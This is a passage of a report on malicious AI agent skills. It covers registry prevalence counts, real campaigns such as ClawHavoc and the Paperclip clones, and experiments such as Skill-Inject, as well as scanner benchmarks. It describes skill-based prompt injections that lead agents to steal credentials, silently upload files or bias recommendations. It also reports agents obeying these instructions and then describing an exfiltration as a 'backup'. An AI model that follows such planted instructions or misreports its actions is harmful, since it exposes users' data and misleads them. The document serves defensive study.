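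Removals also affect the comparison. The Snyk team worked from an archive that included deleted skills, and only 8 of their 76 were still available when they published. In the December study, 17.3% of the listed skills had disappeared before the researchers could examine them. If registries delete malicious skills faster than harmless ones, as seems likely, a count of live skills shows how many malicious ones remain, and an archive is a better guide to how many people tried to publish them.

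Methods also differ in how much they miss. Etteib and colleagues set a strict threshold to limit false alarms. In a laboratory test at that setting, their detector caught 11 of 21 skills with planted attacks. It focuses on written instructions and doesn't target attacks in separate scripts. If all 121 disputed cases were malicious, their estimate of the share of malicious skills would rise from 0.10% to 0.19%.

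The overlap between the researchers' two methods gives a rough estimate of how many disguised skills both missed. Judging selected passages found 68 of the 82 disguised skills, reading the full text found 37, and both methods found 23 of the same skills. Full reading therefore caught about a third of the skills the other method found. If it also caught a third of all disguised skills, there were about 68 × 37 / 23 = 109 of them, 27 more than the researchers confirmed. The real number is probably higher, because the same model judged the skills in both methods and would tend to overlook the same ones.

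Studies differ in how they count copies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues count a skill again if someone republishes it under another name or account. Wang and colleagues removed duplicates from their collection. For a separate test set, they also recovered 597 known malicious skills from ClawHub's archive, compared the files, and found 100 distinct ones. A count of listings can thus be about six times as large as a count of distinct skills. Both counts are legitimate but measure different things, since each listing is another chance for a user to install the attack.

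Much larger percentages usually refer to flags that nobody has reviewed. In the Snyk scan, 13.4% of the skills had at least one critical flag, seven times the share confirmed as malicious. The share of flags that reviewers confirm varies widely between studies. They confirmed 65% of the flags in the study by Wang and colleagues but only 3.7% of the initial candidates in the study by Liu, Chen and colleagues. Scanners also often disagree about the same skill.

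For collections that span several registries, the reviewed counts range from about one malicious skill in 1,000 to one in 375. These are best treated as minimums for early 2026. A later crawl by Liu, Chen and colleagues found 12.6 times as many skills as their January collection, and the malicious share may have changed as the registries grew.

### What malicious skills do

Most of the malicious skills found steal data or credentials. Wang and colleagues classed 359 of their 400 mainly as data theft. Of the 82 disguised skills that Etteib and colleagues found, 35 took passwords, keys or other credentials, and 34 installed malware. The rest switched off safety controls, monitored conversations, connected the agent to an attacker's server or planted hidden instructions.

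Typical attacks combine several steps. In the study by Liu, Chen and colleagues, 75% of the confirmed skills ran commands or outside code, 68% targeted credentials and 57% sent data out. The researchers marked 632 harmful elements in the 157 skills, and 84% of these were in SKILL.md, where a scanner that checks only scripts would miss them.

Wang and colleagues classed only 26 of 400 skills as overriding instructions or deceiving, but they gave each skill a single label for its main behaviour, so a skill that manipulates the agent to steal a password counts as theft. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues allowed several labels and found prompt injection in 91% of their confirmed cases.

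An attack can take only a few lines. One skill in the January collection copies a legitimate 484-line skill for making presentations and adds three lines instructing the agent to run a "backup" script. The script silently uploads the user's files, much as the doctored `match.py` does. Another skill instructs the agent to blind-copy emails to an outside address and not mention it. Etteib and colleagues describe a stock-analysis skill that sends every request through the attacker's server, where the attacker can read or change it. That attack takes one line of configuration and doesn't need to open any local files.

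In 115 of the 157 skills, reviewers found behaviour that nobody could have inferred from the public documentation, most often connections to undisclosed network addresses.

### How few publishers account for the total

One actor published 85 (54.1%) of the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious. These 85 skills each impersonated a different brand, and all shared the same 26 lines of text. They installed software from the attacker's server, although their text stated that users' credentials would never leave the computer. Without them, the malicious share would drop from 0.16% to 0.07%.

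The same actor's skills also contain 370 of the 632 harmful elements, so the statistics on attack techniques mainly describe this actor's methods.

Other studies found similar concentration, though not always as extreme. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues traced more than 40 ClawHub skills to one party that generated them with a program, and Koi Security's audit of the same registry also found a large campaign. Account names can hide such links. Etteib and colleagues found five groups, totalling 19 skills, whose authors appeared independent but used the same infrastructure. A registry can remove many malicious skills at once by recognising a template or shared server, but a new campaign can raise the count just as quickly.

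### Installs, reads and victims

These counts include each malicious skill once, regardless of how many people installed it. In the December study, a "cloud backup" skill that collected access keys had 2,847 downloads. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate download figures, so a high number may be part of the deception.

Rates per skill also don't measure the risk to a typical user. Snyk's scanner raised no critical flags on the 100 most used skills on skills.sh, so people who install only popular skills there may face a much lower risk than the registry-wide rates suggest. However, 9% of those 100 skills fetched outside content in which an attacker could plant instructions.

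An installed skill may do nothing if the agent never opens it or declines to follow it. Some attacks avoid this by putting the harmful command in the set-up instructions, so it runs before the user gives the agent any task. The damage from other attacks depends on how often agents read the skill.

The test runs by Liu, Chen and colleagues also do not show that anyone lost data. The keys that left the containers were fake, so the runs show what the skills would do on a user's machine, but not how often they did it. Estimating the number of victims would require installation records, logs of what agents opened and reports from the people affected.

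## Incidents in public registries

Reports on single campaigns show how malicious skills reached users and who could have stopped them, which a count of such skills doesn't. Most of these reports come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe, so it matters which details somebody else has checked. It also matters whether the person, the agent or the registry made the choice that let the attack through, because a safeguard has to work at that point.

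### Fake prerequisites on ClawHub

ClawHub is the skill registry for OpenClaw users. In early 2026, according to The Hacker News, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could upload a skill to it.

At the start of February, the security company Koi (2026) published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on the site. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov worked with an OpenClaw bot and validated every finding himself. Koi judged 341 skills to be malicious and attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

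The 335 skills were disguised as wallet trackers, video summarisers, automatic updaters and similar utilities. Their documentation looked professional, but its "Prerequisites" section included instructions to install a helper program first. Windows users had to download and run a file, and Mac users had to paste a script into the Terminal. Koi traced the Mac script to a program that matched Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Atomic Stealer steals saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that developers use to log in to servers.

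Trend Micro separately confirmed Koi's finding that ClawHub skills were distributing Atomic Stealer, according to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks. BeyondMachines instead calls the main payload a variant of NovaStealer, but the accounts agree on what the malware was for.

In most of these skills, the user made the decisive choice by running the installer, but the agent could influence that choice. Trend Micro examined 39 skills, largely overlapping with Koi's, whose instructions get the agent to present a fake command-line tool as something the user needs. The company describes the agent as a trusted intermediary for tricking the user. According to VPNCentral's *Malicious OpenClaw Skills Deploy Atomic macOS Stealer Through Fake Driver Prompts*, GPT-4o passed the request on to the user, while Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the intent and refused. This report is second-hand and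 both models are now old, but it shows that an agent can stop this kind of attack before the user has anything to decide.

A few of the other six skills didn't give the user such a decision. Two of them searched a betting market as promised, but a line deep in the working code also gave the attacker access to the computer. Anyone who used either skill for its stated purpose triggered the attack. A third, disguised as a weather tool, sent the agent's configuration file, including the keys stored in it, to an outside address. The last clear chance to stop these attacks was before installation, either at the registry or by inspecting the code.

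Koi sent ClawHub the full list for removal. BeyondMachines reports that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, acknowledged that he could not effectively secure the registry at that point. He added a button for reporting a skill, and ClawHub then hid any skill with more than three unique reports. Each user could have up to 20 reports open at a time. Hiding 341 skills this way would take 1,364 reports from at least 69 users, all of whom would first have to notice something wrong. Four accounts acting together could also hide a harmless skill.

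Many of the skills stayed in the registry's official GitHub repository for several days after the disclosure. Trend Micro found the code of the 39 skills it had identified there and on other skill sites, even after ClawHub had taken down the listings.

The number of victims is unknown. One account behind the campaign had more than 7,000 downloads before its removal, but a download doesn't show that anyone ran the installer. Koi also had a commercial interest in the subject, and its report ends by introducing Clawdex, a skill that checks other skills against Koi's database, and inviting security teams to get in touch.

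### Why the ClawHub totals differ

Other companies soon published their own totals. OpenSourceMalware, which independently reported the same campaign, grouped the skills by upload date. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* describes attackers who registered as developers and uploaded skills in bulk. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* gives Antiy's count. In November the security company Acronis published another figure, reported in Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026).

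| Source | Malicious skills | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSourceMalware | 28, then 386 | Uploads of 27–29 January, then 31 January–2 February |
| Koi, first audit | 341 | The 2,857 skills on ClawHub |
| Antiy, in VPNCentral | 1,184 | Packages from 12 accounts, by 5 February |
| Koi, 16 February | 824 | ClawHub at over 10,700 skills |
| Acronis, in Help Net Security | Over 575 | OpenClaw skills posing as utilities |

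In Koi's own figures, the share of malicious skills fell from 11.9% to at most 7.7% even as their number more than doubled, because the registry nearly quadrupled in about two weeks.

Antiy's total on 5 February was higher than Koi's eleven days later, so growth can't explain the difference. Antiy may have included skills that ClawHub had already removed, or repeated uploads of the same package. Copies matter here, since one account supplied 677 of the 1,184. In Koi's list, more than 20 entries are called `auto-updater` followed by a random suffix. A study could count these as one skill or as more than 20, depending on how it treats copies.

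Acronis's figure covers trojans, cryptocurrency miners and information stealers, so it may include skills unrelated to ClawHavoc. These totals should not be added together.

### A test skill whose linked page changed

In June 2026 the security firm AIR published the results of an experiment on real users. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR wrote a skill that helps people build a landing page with a Google design tool, and submitted it to a GitHub collection that had 156 skills and about 36,000 stars. The skill was added to the collection after a few days. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

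The skill's own files contained no harmful code, but for set-up they referred the agent to a documentation page on a website that AIR controlled. At first, the link led to the design tool's genuine documentation, so anyone who followed it during the review would have found nothing wrong. Once the skill had spread, AIR replaced the page with one that told the agent to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else.

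A competent review can therefore miss the text that matters, because that text doesn't exist yet. The same could happen by accident. If the wholesaler's invoice skill linked to a web page on exchange rates instead of including `foreign-currency.md`, a reviewer who approved the skill in October would not have seen changes made to the page in November. Honest skills often link to outside documentation because software changes. Hoppe (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* that, apart from the address, AIR's set-up instructions would have been good practice in an honest skill for a young product.

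AIR says the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, and that it could have taken full control of every one. Nobody outside the firm has confirmed any of this, and AIR used the end of its report to promote a managed skill marketplace it was about to launch. The count comes from messages the script sent back, so it should reflect agents that ran the script, not just copies of the skill. But only AIR has the messages, and a person who uses agents on two computers might be counted twice.

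Hoppe traced the submission, its review and the skill file on GitHub, where they are public. The security firm Trail of Bits had got past several skill scanners three weeks earlier, and the scanners that AIR tested check only the files submitted to them. The method is therefore credible even if the true number of agents is much smaller.

The file was still publicly available in the collection when Hoppe published his article on 23 September, three months after AIR had explained what it was.

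The collection's maintainers accepted the skill and users installed it without seeing the final instructions. Only the agent read the page after AIR had changed it, so its decision to run the script was decisive. The agent had little reason to suspect the page, because the web address contained the product's name and the skill had told the agent to treat the page as authoritative. Hoppe argues that neither a person nor an agent could have spotted the fake without knowing the tool's real address. A harness that asked the user before running newly downloaded code would have let a person decide, but that person might have had no better grounds for refusing.

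### Clones on skills.sh that turned hostile

A month later, attackers exploited the same gap between review and use, this time by changing the skills themselves. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign from archived pages, the attackers' code history and tests of the skills in a contained environment. The attackers copied Paperclip, a popular AI tool that comes with its own skills, and published the copy under a nearly identical organisation name.

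| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attackers copy the Paperclip project on GitHub |
| 5 July | The copied skills appear on skills.sh, still identical to the originals |
| 6 July | The attackers add malicious code elsewhere in the project |
| 11 July | They add hostile set-up instructions to the skills, which are trending on skills.sh the same day |
| 13 and 20 July | They publish two related packages on PyPI, the public index of Python software, and security researchers soon detect both |
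| 1 August | Zenity notices the skills, which now show over 1.7 million installs |
| 2 August | Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub remove them |

The hostile instructions used progressive disclosure. Each main skill file described a legitimate task, and the harmful command was in a separate set-up guide that the agent was supposed to open only when Paperclip needed installing or starting. Several skills did not contain the command but sent the agent to another skill that led to the guide. A person who read only the SKILL.md of one of these skills would have seen ordinary instructions.

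If the agent followed the guide, it downloaded and ran a program that searched more than 100 locations for passwords, access keys and cloud credentials, then sent what it found to the attackers. In test runs, Zenity captured this program from the attackers' live server and saw it collect credentials, which is good evidence that the attack worked.

Users mistook the clone for the original, and agents ran a command because the guide called it part of the only supported installation, but the decisive failure was the registry's. The skill files were harmless on 5 July, so even a careful reader would have found nothing wrong. When their content later changed, Skills.sh kept the same listing, with its install count and its place among the trending skills. The hostile version stayed up for about three weeks. On PyPI, security researchers spotted the attackers' first package in under two hours and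 the second within one hour, although both continued to record downloads until 26 July.

If skills.sh had tied each listing to a fixed version and treated a change as a new submission, the clones would have had to pass a second check on 11 July, though that check might not have caught them.

### What 1.7 million installs count

The headline of TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* puts the 1.7 million figure next to the word "victims". According to Zenity, the figure is the total number of installs displayed for a whole family of skills. Zenity says it doesn't know how many unique victims there were.

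One person can account for many installs because Skills.sh counts installations, not users. Somebody who sets up the same skill on a laptop and a server may count twice. The total also adds together the counts for each skill in the family, which shared a repository and referred to one another. Several of them showed counts near 300,000. If the family had six skills, as it did in the July rankings, and people usually installed them all, 1.7 million installs would represent about 283,000 installations of the full set. Publishers can also inflate such figures, as the Snyk researchers warned about ClawHub, and no independent record exists to check these against.

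After installation, credentials could be stolen only if the agent opened the set-up guide or otherwise started the malicious code, the harness let the program run, and the computer held credentials in one of the places the program searched. Someone who already used the genuine Paperclip might have installed a cloned planning skill without ever needing the guide.

Most of the recorded installs came after the skills turned hostile, although the earlier harmless period mattered because it gave the listing a history. On 11 July, the day of the change, the skills.sh ranking showed 46,600 installs across six skills. If that was a running total, it is less than 3% of the final figure. The ranking covered trends over 24 hours, so it may have been a single day's installs, but even a full week at that rate would give only about 326,000, or a fifth of the final figure.

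Zenity (2026) announced the research on 6 August together with AI Total, its new service for testing skills by running them, so it had a commercial reason to publicise a large number. The announcement also mentions another malicious skill, which it doesn't name, with more than 250,000 installs. Zenity's main report is more careful than the headlines that followed, and states three times that the number of installs is not the number of unique users or victims.

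### Why removal leaves copies behind

Vercel and GitHub acted within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity, far faster than ClawHub had in February. But deleting a listing doesn't delete the copies that users have already installed on their computers. An agent can still find an installed skill's description at startup and open the skill. Copies may also remain in other people's repositories and on sites that collect skills from several sources. If a registry took down a doctored `invoice-matching`, someone at the wholesaler would still have to find out and delete the installed folder.

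Even deleting the folder is not enough if the malicious code has already run, because the attackers can keep using any passwords and keys they copied until the owner changes them. Zenity advises anyone whose agent ran the code to treat both the agent and its computer as compromised. It advises others who installed the skills to check network records for contact with the attackers' server, and to replace their credentials if they can't rule out that the code ran.

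### A new campaign in November

On 26 November 2026, AIR, the firm behind the June experiment, reported a real campaign it called TrojanPony. An attacker had been publishing "improved" copies of popular skills and plugins for coding agents since July. The copies kept their original functions but included a hidden Windows program that installs credential-stealing malware.

Clubic's *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe* reports that five of the fakes appeared in GitHub's trending lists with 2,482 stars between them, and that AIR believes the attacker bought the stars. One copy was on skills.sh with passing marks from three security scanners. It was still there on 29 November, and Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026) reports that AIR did not confirm its status after that date.

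In the most copied fake, the installation command itself started the malware. Whether the malware ran therefore depended on which copy the person chose to install, not on the agent's judgement. The registry contributed to that choice by displaying three favourable audits next to the command.

AIR counted 487 public repositories containing the malicious files. Infobae points out that this figure does not measure how many computers were infected or people affected. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) adds that 20 of the repositories belonged to a real developer whose access token the attacker had stolen, so a familiar author's name did not guarantee that a skill was safe. The attacker's original account was gone by the time AIR published, but 413 copies of its repositories were still online under other accounts.

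## Experiments with hostile skills

Real campaigns show how hostile skills reach users, but rarely how often agents obey them. Researchers can measure how often agents obey by writing hostile skills and running them in a safe environment. For a hostile skill to harm a user, it has to appear in a search, and the agent has to choose it over other skills and follow its instructions. Most experiments test one of these stages and assume the others succeed, so their success rates don't measure the chance that a hostile skill in a registry will harm a user.

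### Rising in a registry's search results

In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (May 2026), Saha, Faghih and Feizi tested whether an author can raise a skill's search ranking without changing what the skill does. They took 100 skills from ClawHub, the top 20 in each of five categories such as email and travel. They then used a program to choose about 20 tokens to add to each SKILL.md, roughly 1% of the average file, to make it look more similar to a likely search.

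With an OpenAI embedding model, the altered file scored higher than the original in 86% of cases. It reached the top ten in 80% of cases and the top three in 56%. The top-three figure is stronger evidence, because each altered skill competed with only the 20 skills in its category. Chance alone would put about half of them in the top ten and about 15% in the top three.

The attacker must also be able to query the registry's own search model. When the program chose the text using a different embedding model, the altered files still ranked above the originals about 80% of the time, but by so little that only about half reached the top ten.

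Popularity can offset the effect. ClawHub also counts downloads, and Saha and colleagues imitated its ranking with the formula

score = word match + similarity of meaning + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads).

An altered skill with 579 downloads, the average in a sample of 3,000, beat the baseline in 74% of cases. An altered skill with no downloads won 94% of comparisons with newly published skills at launch but only 40% an hour later, presumably because the other skills had some downloads by then. A publisher could fake ten downloads, which would add 0.19 to a skill's score if the logarithm in the scoring formula is natural.

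In the SkillRouter results, indexing the full text of skills found the correct one more often. But it also lets every skill author influence the ranking with text that few users read. In the examples Saha and colleagues print, the added text is a string of loosely related words that anyone who opened the file would notice.

### Choosing between identical skills

In a second experiment, the same researchers gave an agent two skills that did the same job. By their account, the only difference was a sentence added to one skill's description. The sentence made one of four kinds of claim: that the skill was better than others, that the agent should pick it, that its author kept it up to date, or that it was secure and trusted.

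An agent's preference is easier to interpret when the two skills do exactly the same thing. If they differ in what they can do, an agent that prefers the one with the bolder description may have found the better skill. If they don't, each should be chosen about half the time, and a consistent preference must come from the wording or some other difference in how the skills appear.

Each of the 100 skills had four altered versions, one per claim, and five user requests, giving 2,000 trials per model. On average, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B chose the altered skill in 77.6% of trials. Claims of superiority and direct instructions to pick the skill worked best, but all four kinds had an effect. The agent could open both files before choosing, so it could have seen that their instructions matched.

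In the printed examples, the altered skill's name also ends in "-pro", and in the one test scenario shown in full, the skill is also listed first. Either difference could make a model more likely to choose it. Without a trial that changes only the name, it is unclear how much of the 27.6 points above chance comes from the sentence. The wording probably does matter, since the four kinds of claim had different effects and the name ending was presumably the same for all of them.

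An agent can compare a claim about what a skill does with the body of the file, but it can't check claims that the skill is secure or that its author maintains it in the same way. A harness would therefore do better to take that information from the registry's records than from the description.

### Influence through a shared prompt

*Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) studies a less obvious attack. Many people copy long, ready-made prompts from public collections. An attacker could publish both a prompt and a skill that mention the same needs and technical details. Neither text tells the agent which skill to use, but the attacker's skill describes what the prompt asks for more exactly than competing skills do.

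The researchers had eight models choose one of seven skills from the same field, using eight target skills and 480 prompts. The models picked the target in 15.2% of trials with the original texts, close to the one in seven expected by chance, and in 63.5% with the matched texts. In a separate comparison, they picked it 73.5% of the time with matched texts and 83.3% with an open instruction to use it.

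Newer models were mostly easier to influence. The matched texts raised the target skill's share by 11.5 points for Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, and by 66.4 points for GPT-5.1, from 10.5% to 76.9%. This makes sense if the attack depends on the model carefully comparing requests with descriptions. The added technical details describe things the target skill supports, so an agent that picks it is arguably choosing correctly for the request it received, although the user doesn't know that somebody wrote the request to suit that skill.

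Seven technically experienced human reviewers would have blocked the matched texts in only 2.9% of their judgments, compared with 91.4% for the open instruction.

The attack depends on the user installing the target skill and then copying the attacker's prompt. When users wrote their own requests and only the description had changed, the target's share rose from 15.4% to 27.4%, which is a better estimate of what a skill author can achieve alone. The descriptions came from collections of MCP servers, not SKILL.md folders. The models only had to name a skill, and Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the choice led to harm.

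### Why separating instructions from data doesn't work here

Once an agent opens a hostile skill, the attack becomes a form of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for a model in text it reads while working. The usual defences try to keep instructions and data apart. Some mark outside text as data, some train the model not to obey commands in it, and others scan it for commands. These defences all suit material such as the supplier's letter.

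Defenses that separate instructions from data don't suit skills, because the agent is meant to follow the instructions in a skill. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that the skill format defines no such separation for an agent to enforce. Stricter designs fix the agent's plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. These don't suit skills either, because a skill is supposed to change the plan.

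The agent therefore has to judge individual instructions, and the text often isn't enough to do so. For example, the invoice skill might include an instruction to copy the finished spreadsheet to a server. The same wording could describe a sensible backup if the server belongs to the wholesaler, or theft if it belongs to a stranger.

Within days of the skill format's launch, Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko demonstrated such an attack in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (2025). They altered a copy of Anthropic's presentation skill so that it sent finished slides to an outside address under the pretext of a backup. Claude Code sent the slides and then reported that it had made a backup.

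Earlier in the task, Claude Code had asked for permission to run Python commands, and the researchers had chosen not to be asked again. That approval also covered the upload. A user who approved each command separately would have had another chance to stop the upload, but only if they recognised that the backup was fake.

In Claude's web version, limits on network traffic blocked the same upload. Schmotz and colleagues then got Claude to show the user a link that would leak a password from the slides only if the user opened it. The paper is a demonstration and gives no success rate.

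### Skill-Inject

In February, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) published a larger test, *Skill-Inject*. It places hostile instructions in 23 otherwise legitimate skills and pairs them with ordinary tasks, for 202 combinations. Some instructions are plainly harmful, such as deleting the user's files or encrypting them for ransom. Others, like the backup, could be legitimate in the right circumstances.

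The researchers ran the ambiguous instructions under three conditions: with no further guidance, with a security policy added to the agent's standing instructions that forbade the action, and with one that authorised it. The table shows how often eight of the models, each in its maker's own harness, carried out the added instruction.

| Model | Ambiguous, no policy | Ambiguous, forbidden | Ambiguous, authorised | Plainly harmful |
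|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6% | 56.8% | 85.6% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 59.7% | 25.9% | 53.2% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 57.6% | 45.3% | 74.8% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 42.4% | 68.3% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4% | 24.5% | 30.9% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.2% | 6.5% | 21.6% | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 7.2% | 1.4% | 15.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6% | 2.9% | 12.2% | 8.5% |

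The first column doesn't count clear failures, because an agent without a policy can't know whether the backup server is genuine. The second and fourth columns do count clear failures, and the models differ widely on them. A policy against the action cut GPT-5.2's rate by more than three quarters but barely affected Gemini 3 Pro's. Each policy was written for a particular attack, whereas a firm writing one in advance may not cover the action an attacker picks.

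A low rate does not always show good judgement. Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rates in most columns, but without a policy it completed only 65% of the users' tasks, compared with 96% for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Opus almost always refused the action even when the policy authorised it, and in one run it described the policy as part of the attack. That suspicion is sensible in a test like this, but it would cause problems for a firm with a real backup rule.

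Hostile actions succeeded more often when placed in a bundled script than when written as text in SKILL.md. The success rates were 71.8% and 53.8% respectively for ambiguous actions, and 62.8% and 53.7% for harmful ones. In many cases the agent ran the script without reading it first, which the format encourages because it is designed to save tokens. Attackers also succeeded more often when they controlled one sentence of the skill's description. Even when a policy forbade the action, this raised the average success rate across three models from 26.1% to 43.7%.

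The researchers also placed each harmful instruction at five different points in the file and counted the attack as successful if it worked at any of them. Attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded for 38.9% of the instructions, about twice the single-run rate of 18.3%. If the five attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 64% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two tests share only some of their instructions, but it suggests that the model reliably refuses some instructions and is vulnerable to others.

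The exact figures should be treated with caution because the paper's text and detailed results disagree. For the condition without a policy, the text gives 41.0% for Haiku 4.5 and 79.0% for Gemini 3 Flash, while the detailed results, used here, give 8.6% and 67.6%. Haiku 4.5 has the lowest figure and Gemini 3 Flash the highest in both versions. Schmotz and colleagues informed some model providers, including Anthropic, before publication, but the paper quotes no reply.

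### Changing how an agent compares options

A hostile skill can bias an agent's choices without making it do anything forbidden. In *A Finger on the Scale*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered skills that help an agent choose between products, so that the agent favoured one product. The altered skills add plausible criteria, rules for close cases and worked examples. They contain no instruction to pick the favoured product, although the examples may name it.

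The September study used two tasks. In one, the agent recommends a sports product, and the skill favours the brand Li-Ning. In the other, it picks one of five Python packages for handling data, and the skill favours Polars. The request, the list of candidates and their order stay the same, so only the skill can shift the choice. Each task has 50 requests, each run three times. The table shows how often the agent picked the favoured option with the original skill and with the altered one.

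| Model or agent | Li-Ning, original → altered | Polars, original → altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.3% → 81.3% | 0.0% → 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v4-Flash | 41.3% → 70.7% | 0.7% → 80.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 50.7% → 70.7% | 0.0% → 90.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.0% → 91.3% | 0.0% → 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 34.7% → 68.0% | 2.0% → 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.3% → 56.0% | 6.7% → 74.7% |
| Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 | 41.3% → 70.0% | 1.3% → 60.7% |
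| Codex-compatible agent with DeepSeek v4-Flash | 44.0% → 72.7% | 0.0% → 94.0% |

The researchers developed the altered skills using Haiku 4.5 and 30 of the requests, then left them unchanged. The skills worked about as well or better on the other 20 requests (80.0% for Li-Ning and 75.0% for Polars), and also on models they had not been tuned for. A neutral addition of the same length had almost no effect on the shopping task, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the shift.

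A user would have trouble noticing this, because the agent answers the question, recommends a real product and gives reasons. The resulting code may still be worse, as an automated judge scored its quality at 0.506 with the altered skill and 0.558 with the original. Li and colleagues judged each sample once and ran no tests on the code, so they don't claim to have shown that it works less well.

Good skills also shift an agent's choices, as `viper-configuration` did in SWE-Skills-Bench, so a shift doesn't prove bad intent. A programmer who sincerely prefers Polars might write much the same criteria as someone paid to promote it. The difference is the paid author's undisclosed interest, which may not appear in either the skill file or the agent's answer.

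### What happens before and after the agent reads the file

Skill-Inject tests hostile skills that the user has already installed and that suit the task. An attacker can't count on either condition, so the rates overstate the danger from an average malicious listing. A determined attacker may exceed these rates, because the benchmark's instructions are simple and not tailored to a particular model.

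An attack can also fail because the agent never opens the file. *SkillHarm* (2026) reports that this explained many apparent failures and that agents seldom refused outright. Attacks succeeded in up to 86.3% of runs in one setting and up to 69.3% in a stricter one, which required a change that lasted into a later session. Counting only runs in which the agent used the hostile file raised the success rate by up to 32.1% for Claude Opus 4.7.

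Agents that ignore most of a long skill list are therefore accidentally safer from hostile skills. They could lose some of that protection if training teaches them to read skills more reliably, or if a search step shows them the skill that looks relevant.

The models tested in Skill-Inject are now old, but later results suggest that newer ones are still vulnerable. *One Skill, Two Masters* (2026) covers five kinds of harm, including disclosing, altering and deleting data. In its tests on Skill-Inject's skills, Claude Haiku 5.5 in Claude Code caused the harm in 67% to 84% of cases and GPT-6 Luna in Codex in 79% to 88%, depending on the kind of harm. Both also completed 93% to 99% of the users' tasks, so a user who checked only the finished work would usually have seen nothing wrong. The harm rates can't be compared directly with those for Haiku 4.5 because the attacks are different.

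Resistance to one kind of injection doesn't guarantee resistance to another. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 withstood all 140 handwritten attacks in a web browser, yet hostile skill files could make the same models fail at coding tasks. The paper notes that this result doesn't show how common such files are in real collections. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection in general, found that newer or more capable models weren't consistently more resistant. An automated judge rated 26.3% of attacked runs as compromised for GPT-5, 12.6% for GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano.

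Each test shows harm only in its own setup. Skill-Inject's agents ran in isolated containers with only the files for the task, and a model then searched the command history and files for signs that the agent had carried out the attack. This is better evidence than an agent's stated intention to comply. But the same command could do nothing on a computer that blocks unknown network addresses, or a great deal of damage on one that holds the keys to a company's servers.

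*Surviving the Router* (2026) uses a more realistic test, with SkillRouter's 75 tasks and roughly 80,000 skills. An attack can succeed only if the search returns the hostile skill from this library and the agent then runs its script. Because 51 of the tasks require several skills, the researchers can also measure whether one hostile skill can affect a whole group of related tasks.

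## Tests of scanners and other safeguards

Agents carry out hostile instructions often enough that users have good reason to keep hostile skills out of their libraries. Scanners check a skill before anyone installs it and label it safe or suspicious. ClawHub and skills.sh now show scanner results beside their listings. Other safeguards apply later, when someone updates the library or when the agent acts on a skill, and some of these also protect against skills that are merely wrong or out of date.

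### What a scanner can inspect

In the doctored copy of `invoice-matching`, the script `match.py` uploads the invoices to an outside server. SKILL.md lists only four ordinary steps, so a scanner must also read the code to find the upload. Simple scanners use fixed rules to look for known patterns, such as a command that sends files to an outside address. Others give the files to a language model, which can also assess whether matching invoices requires an upload.

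A scanner can also look beyond the skill's own files, for example at documentation in the source repository. A mention of a backup server there would make the upload less suspicious. An agent can run the skill in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, while software records which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. This would reveal the upload only if the agent ran the script during the test.

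Researchers test scanners on skills they have already labelled malicious or harmless. Recall is the share of malicious skills the scanner flags, and precision is the share of flagged skills that are malicious. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless skills the scanner flags. Neither recall nor precision is enough on its own, because a scanner can get perfect recall by flagging every skill and perfect precision by flagging only one obviously malicious skill.

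### Twelve scanner configurations on one test set

In June, *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 configurations of skill scanners on 4,000 harmless skills and 3,944 malicious ones. A language model wrote 3,214 of the malicious skills, 703 came from ClawHub, and 27 came from the test suites of existing scanners.

The generated skills had to pass a test run. The researchers installed each one for OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, in an isolated container and gave the agent a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose. Software recorded the agent's files, programs and network connections. A skill passed if this record contained one of the signs of harm listed in advance, or if GPT-5.4-mini judged with at least 70% confidence that the intended behaviour had occurred. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed.

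The test run's evidence is strongest for attacks that execute code, because these leave traces in the system's records. For the 1,300 generated attacks that consist only of written instructions, the test run relies mainly on the model's judgement. Such a skill also passed if the agent recognised the instruction and refused it, so a pass doesn't always mean the attack worked. Two reviewers later examined 300 of the generated skills and agreed with every label. They also reviewed the 703 real skills by hand.

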